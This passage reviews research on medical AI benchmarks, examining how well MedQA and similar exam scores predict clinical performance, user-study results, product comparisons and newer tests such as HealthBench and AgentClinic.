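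Alaa and colleagues also compared the content of the questions with that of the notes. MedQA had proportionally more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment, and its cases mentioned far fewer medical concepts than real notes did.

### 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, used published research to test whether models with higher benchmark scores also did better on clinical tasks, such as diagnosis or answering patients' questions. They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies, each of which had compared at least three models on such a task.

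Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two tests:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With three models, ρ is 0.5 if only the top two swap places.

They also report Kendall's tau, which compares models in pairs. With no ties, the share of pairs in the same order on both tests is (1 + tau) / 2. The table includes two benchmarks with no medical content, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks).

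| Benchmark | Spearman's ρ with clinical results | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.588 | 0.520 | 76% |
| MedMCQA | 0.539 | 0.487 | 74% |
| PubMedQA | 0.390 | 0.322 | 66% |
| GSM8K | 0.540 | 0.464 | 73% |
| HumanEval | 0.524 | 0.465 | 73% |

The correlation of 0.59 is for MedQA alone, the best predictor of the fifteen benchmarks, although the abstract presents it as the figure for benchmark scores in general. At that correlation, the higher-scoring of two models on MedQA also did better on the clinical task about three times in four.

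MedQA scores predicted performance on some tasks much better than on others. The correlation was 0.80 for treatment, though this was based on only five tasks, and 0.70 for both diagnosis and clinical knowledge. It fell to 0.52 for answering patients, 0.48 for overall management and 0.28 for extracting information from text. MedQA scores are therefore very little help to a hospital choosing a model to extract data from records.

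Benchmark scores correlated more strongly with each other than with the clinical results. The correlation between MedQA and MedMCQA was 0.95, and the average among the medical benchmarks was 0.79. PubMedQA correlated less strongly, at 0.54 with MedQA and 0.56 with MedMCQA. The gap between the benchmark and clinical correlations is probably partly statistical. The correlation between MedQA and MedMCQA came from 112 models ranging from very weak to very strong, whereas each clinical task included an average of 3.6 models, sometimes tested on only a few dozen cases. Small samples add noise, which lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is strong.

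"Clinical" is also a loose label in this dataset, since two-thirds of the results came from multiple-choice questions and 39% from board examinations or quizzes. MedQA scores correlated at 0.76 with the board examinations and 0.54 with clinical cases, so the 0.59 correlation partly measures how well one exam predicts another. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically because nobody had published them.

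### What a correlation of 0.59 can establish

The correlation is good evidence that MedQA scores help predict which of two models will do better on other medical tasks, but it does not show how well either will do. If every model's clinical accuracy were half its MedQA accuracy, the correlation would be 1, yet a model that scored 90% on MedQA would be right for only 45% of patients.

School mathematics problems predicted the clinical results as well as MedMCQA did, although knowing how to solve them does not help anyone treat a patient. MedQA's advantage over the mathematics test was only 0.05. The benchmark and clinical scores are therefore more likely to be related because newer and larger models are better at most things than because both depend on medical knowledge.

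For the same reason, raising a model's MedQA score may not improve its clinical work. Kim and Yoon found that medically tuned models did not do substantially better on clinical tasks than general models of similar size, and suggested that tuning may have fitted them too closely to exam-style text. Warner and colleagues found that medical models generally beat the general models they were built on, but their evidence came largely from benchmarks, so both results can be true.

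The correlation is least useful for choosing among the best models, because their MedQA scores are so close together. A standard formula from educational testing estimates how much a correlation shrinks when the range of scores narrows:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation across all models, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the narrower group divided by that in the full group. If MedQA scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across all models but only 3 points among the leaders, u is 0.2 and a correlation of 0.59 falls to about 0.14. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship, so it is only approximate for ranks. Kim and Yoon's data end in January 2025 and include few models with scores near the ceiling, so 0.59 is probably far too high an estimate of the correlation among the leading models of late 2026.

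### Members of the public with a chatbot

A model's clinical value also depends on the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized experiment with 1,298 UK adults. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls it the largest user study of language models for helping the public make medical decisions.

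The experiment worked as follows:

1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.
2. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.
3. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.
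4. Participants chose one of five courses of action and named the conditions they had considered.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

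The transcripts show that the models' advantage disappeared partly because users often left out important details. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, compared with 94.9% when given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many users also failed to include a correct suggestion in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users were not good at telling which ones to keep.

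Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice users received. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models scored higher on these questions than users did at naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than users did at choosing an action in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The models' scores on the questions were largely uncorrelated with the users' scores.

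The study is strong evidence that a good MedQA score does not guarantee good results for users. It is weaker evidence about whether MedQA can rank models, since it tested only three. Most of the comparison was between scenarios, averaging about 24 questions each, and people may find a scenario hard for reasons unrelated to a model's knowledge. Participants were also acting out a case instead of worrying about their own symptoms.

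Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing details. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. MedQA scores cannot show whether they will, because the benchmark never requires a model to ask a question.

Doctors have had similar difficulties. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

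### Clinical products against general models

In June 2026 Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health and his colleagues published a comparison of products made for doctors with general models in *Nature Medicine*. The products were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The researchers used 500 MedQA questions, 500 items from HealthBench, a newer test of health conversations, and 100 queries that physicians had put to a language model at work. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives these scores:

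| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Twelve clinicians rated the answers to the real queries without knowing which system had written them. They preferred all three general models to both clinical products, which did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

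MedQA ranked the two groups in the same order as the clinicians did, but its scores were a poor guide to the size of the gap between them. Claude Opus 4.6 led OpenEvidence by 14.4 points on HealthBench but by only 0.6 points on MedQA, far less than the sampling margin of about 3.7 points. Gemini also scored higher than GPT-5.2 on MedQA but lower on HealthBench.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute the study caused. Peer reviewers had warned that general models may have trained on the public questions and answers, so the team added the physicians' queries. Contamination could easily explain Claude's small MedQA lead. It is less likely to explain Gemini's lead of almost eight points, especially since the clinical products' makers do not disclose which models they use, and those models may also have been trained on the questions.

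OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest, but the researchers stand by their results and disclosures. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than general models, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers. Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence had earlier advertised a perfect score on the USMLE, and asks whether people would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the product had done badly.

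The clinicians' ratings are the most useful part of the comparison because the questions came from clinical practice. But MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that general models may benefit from being more fluent and conversational. None of the three tests measured whether patients did better.

### Newer tests and how they are marked

Researchers have built several tests to cover what exam questions leave out:

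| Test | What the model has to do | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Reply in a health conversation | A model applies criteria written by physicians |
| MedHELM | Carry out a range of clinical and administrative tasks | Depends on the task; several models judge open answers |
| MedXpertQA | Answer specialist-level questions with up to ten options | Comparison with an answer key |
| AgentClinic | Interview a simulated patient and make a diagnosis | Comparison with the known diagnosis |

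HealthBench, from OpenAI, has 5,000 conversations and criteria from 262 physicians in 26 specialties, according to Bang (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grading model decides which ones a reply meets. The score for a reply is

score = points earned / total positive points available

Suppose a user reports chest pain. Under the criteria, a reply might earn 10 points for advising emergency care and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and lose 5 for stating a definite diagnosis. A reply that advises emergency care but also states a definite diagnosis would score 5 out of a possible 15 points, or 33%. Unlike an answer key, this method gives partial credit and can penalise harmful advice.

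Its weakness is that scores depend on the grading model and on what the criteria reward. Warner and colleagues replaced HealthBench's original grader with a cheaper one, so their scores may not match other people's. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) questions the use of model-based marking as an objective measure because it found the marking so unstable. Criteria can also favour long lists. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of research on emergency cases, the blogger allenlimd argues that marking schemes which reward naming many possible diagnoses help models most when little is known about the patient.

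MedHELM covers tasks that licensing exams don't, such as writing notes, communicating with patients and handling administration. Much of its data is private to protect patients, but Warner and colleagues object that this prevents other researchers from repeating the tests.

MedXpertQA keeps the multiple-choice format but has harder questions. With ten options instead of four, random guessing scores 10% on average rather than 25%, and ruling out a few wrong answers helps less. This reduces some problems of the format, but the benchmark still does not test conversation or the use of patient records.

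AgentClinic turns written cases, including some from MedQA, into consultations. One model plays the doctor and another plays the patient, who reveals symptoms only when asked. The doctor can also request test results before giving a diagnosis. This tests information gathering, but simulated patients may not behave like real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with models, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. The simulated users' scores showed no relationship to real users' scores for naming conditions, and only a weak relationship for choosing an action. A high AgentClinic score therefore should be checked against results with real patients, as much as a high MedQA score should.

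### High scores on the newer tests

HealthBench scores are already rising. Bang's 2025 review reports a score of 60%, and GPT-5.2 scored 88 in Oermann's comparison. The two figures may not be comparable, since Oermann's team used 500 of the 5,000 items. TechTarget describes those 500 as measuring agreement with expert clinicians, and they may be easier than the rest. Warner and colleagues still found HealthBench among the hardest of their open-ended benchmarks.

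Models had more room to improve on MedXpertQA, the hardest benchmark with an answer key in Warner and colleagues' comparison. Even the large downloadable models averaged only about 29% on it. The comparison included many weak models and none from late 2026, so it does not show how close the best current models are to the maximum score.

A test built from real hospital records can still become easy for models. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* gives the example of EHRNoteQA, on which GPT-4 already scored above 90%.

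Bang reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that leading models scored 84% to 90% on knowledge tests but 45% to 69% on tests of practice. He calls this a "knowledge-practice gap" and concludes that exam scores are misleading evidence of clinical readiness. The conclusion may be right, but the gap between these ranges is weak evidence for it. A HealthBench score of 60% means that a model earned 60% of the points on a physician's list, not that it treated 60% of patients correctly, and a good doctor might also score well below 100%. Low scores can also come from difficulty alone, as most models do badly on MedXpertQA even though it is a multiple-choice knowledge test.

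Bang cites a study that makes a better comparison by using the same cases in two formats. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% in conversations with simulated patients, which is much stronger evidence that conversation itself causes difficulty.

### Dropping exam benchmarks or keeping them

Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in *NEJM AI* in February 2025 that exam benchmarks distract researchers from more useful tests. In the Science News article *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Raji says that exams became popular because they are easy to obtain and run, and that people then took high scores as a reason to try models on real patients. The exams cannot show how a model will fail at summarising notes or talking to a patient, and they reflect the knowledge of physicians but not of nurses and other staff. Raji wants researchers to build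 tests from records of how hospitals use these systems. In one review, only 5% of the studies used real patient data.

Alaa and colleagues, who include Raji, make a narrower case. They want to keep public benchmarks, because most researchers cannot test a model inside a hospital, but they would require evidence that each benchmark predicts performance in clinical use. Hospitals could check a benchmark against their own records and publish the validity scores without sharing patient data.

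The usual defence of MedQA is that it can rule out unsuitable models. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) treats knowledge benchmarks as an early signal that is not enough to establish readiness, and *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) calls benchmarks necessary but not sufficient. On this view, a model that often picks the wrong treatment from four options should not advise patients, even if it converses well, and it is better to discover this with a test that costs a few dollars than during a trial.

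That argument is sound for tools that give medical advice, but much weaker for tools that only extract data from records, because MedQA's correlation with that task is 0.28. A minimum check is also useful only if some models fail it, and all fourteen models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, even Llama 3.1 8B, passed the 60% mark on MedQA. A 90% threshold would have excluded six of them, but none of the studies above links that score, or any other, to safe performance with patients.

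The two positions are partly compatible. Raji objects mainly to the attention that exam scores receive and the claims people base on them, and a developer can run MedQA in an afternoon without overvaluing the score or basing such claims on it. The disagreement over what should count as sufficient evidence is harder to resolve. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public release, which takes months, while developers now release new models every few weeks. A hospital may therefore have to decide whether results from an older model still apply to its replacement, and it cannot settle that from a higher MedQA score.
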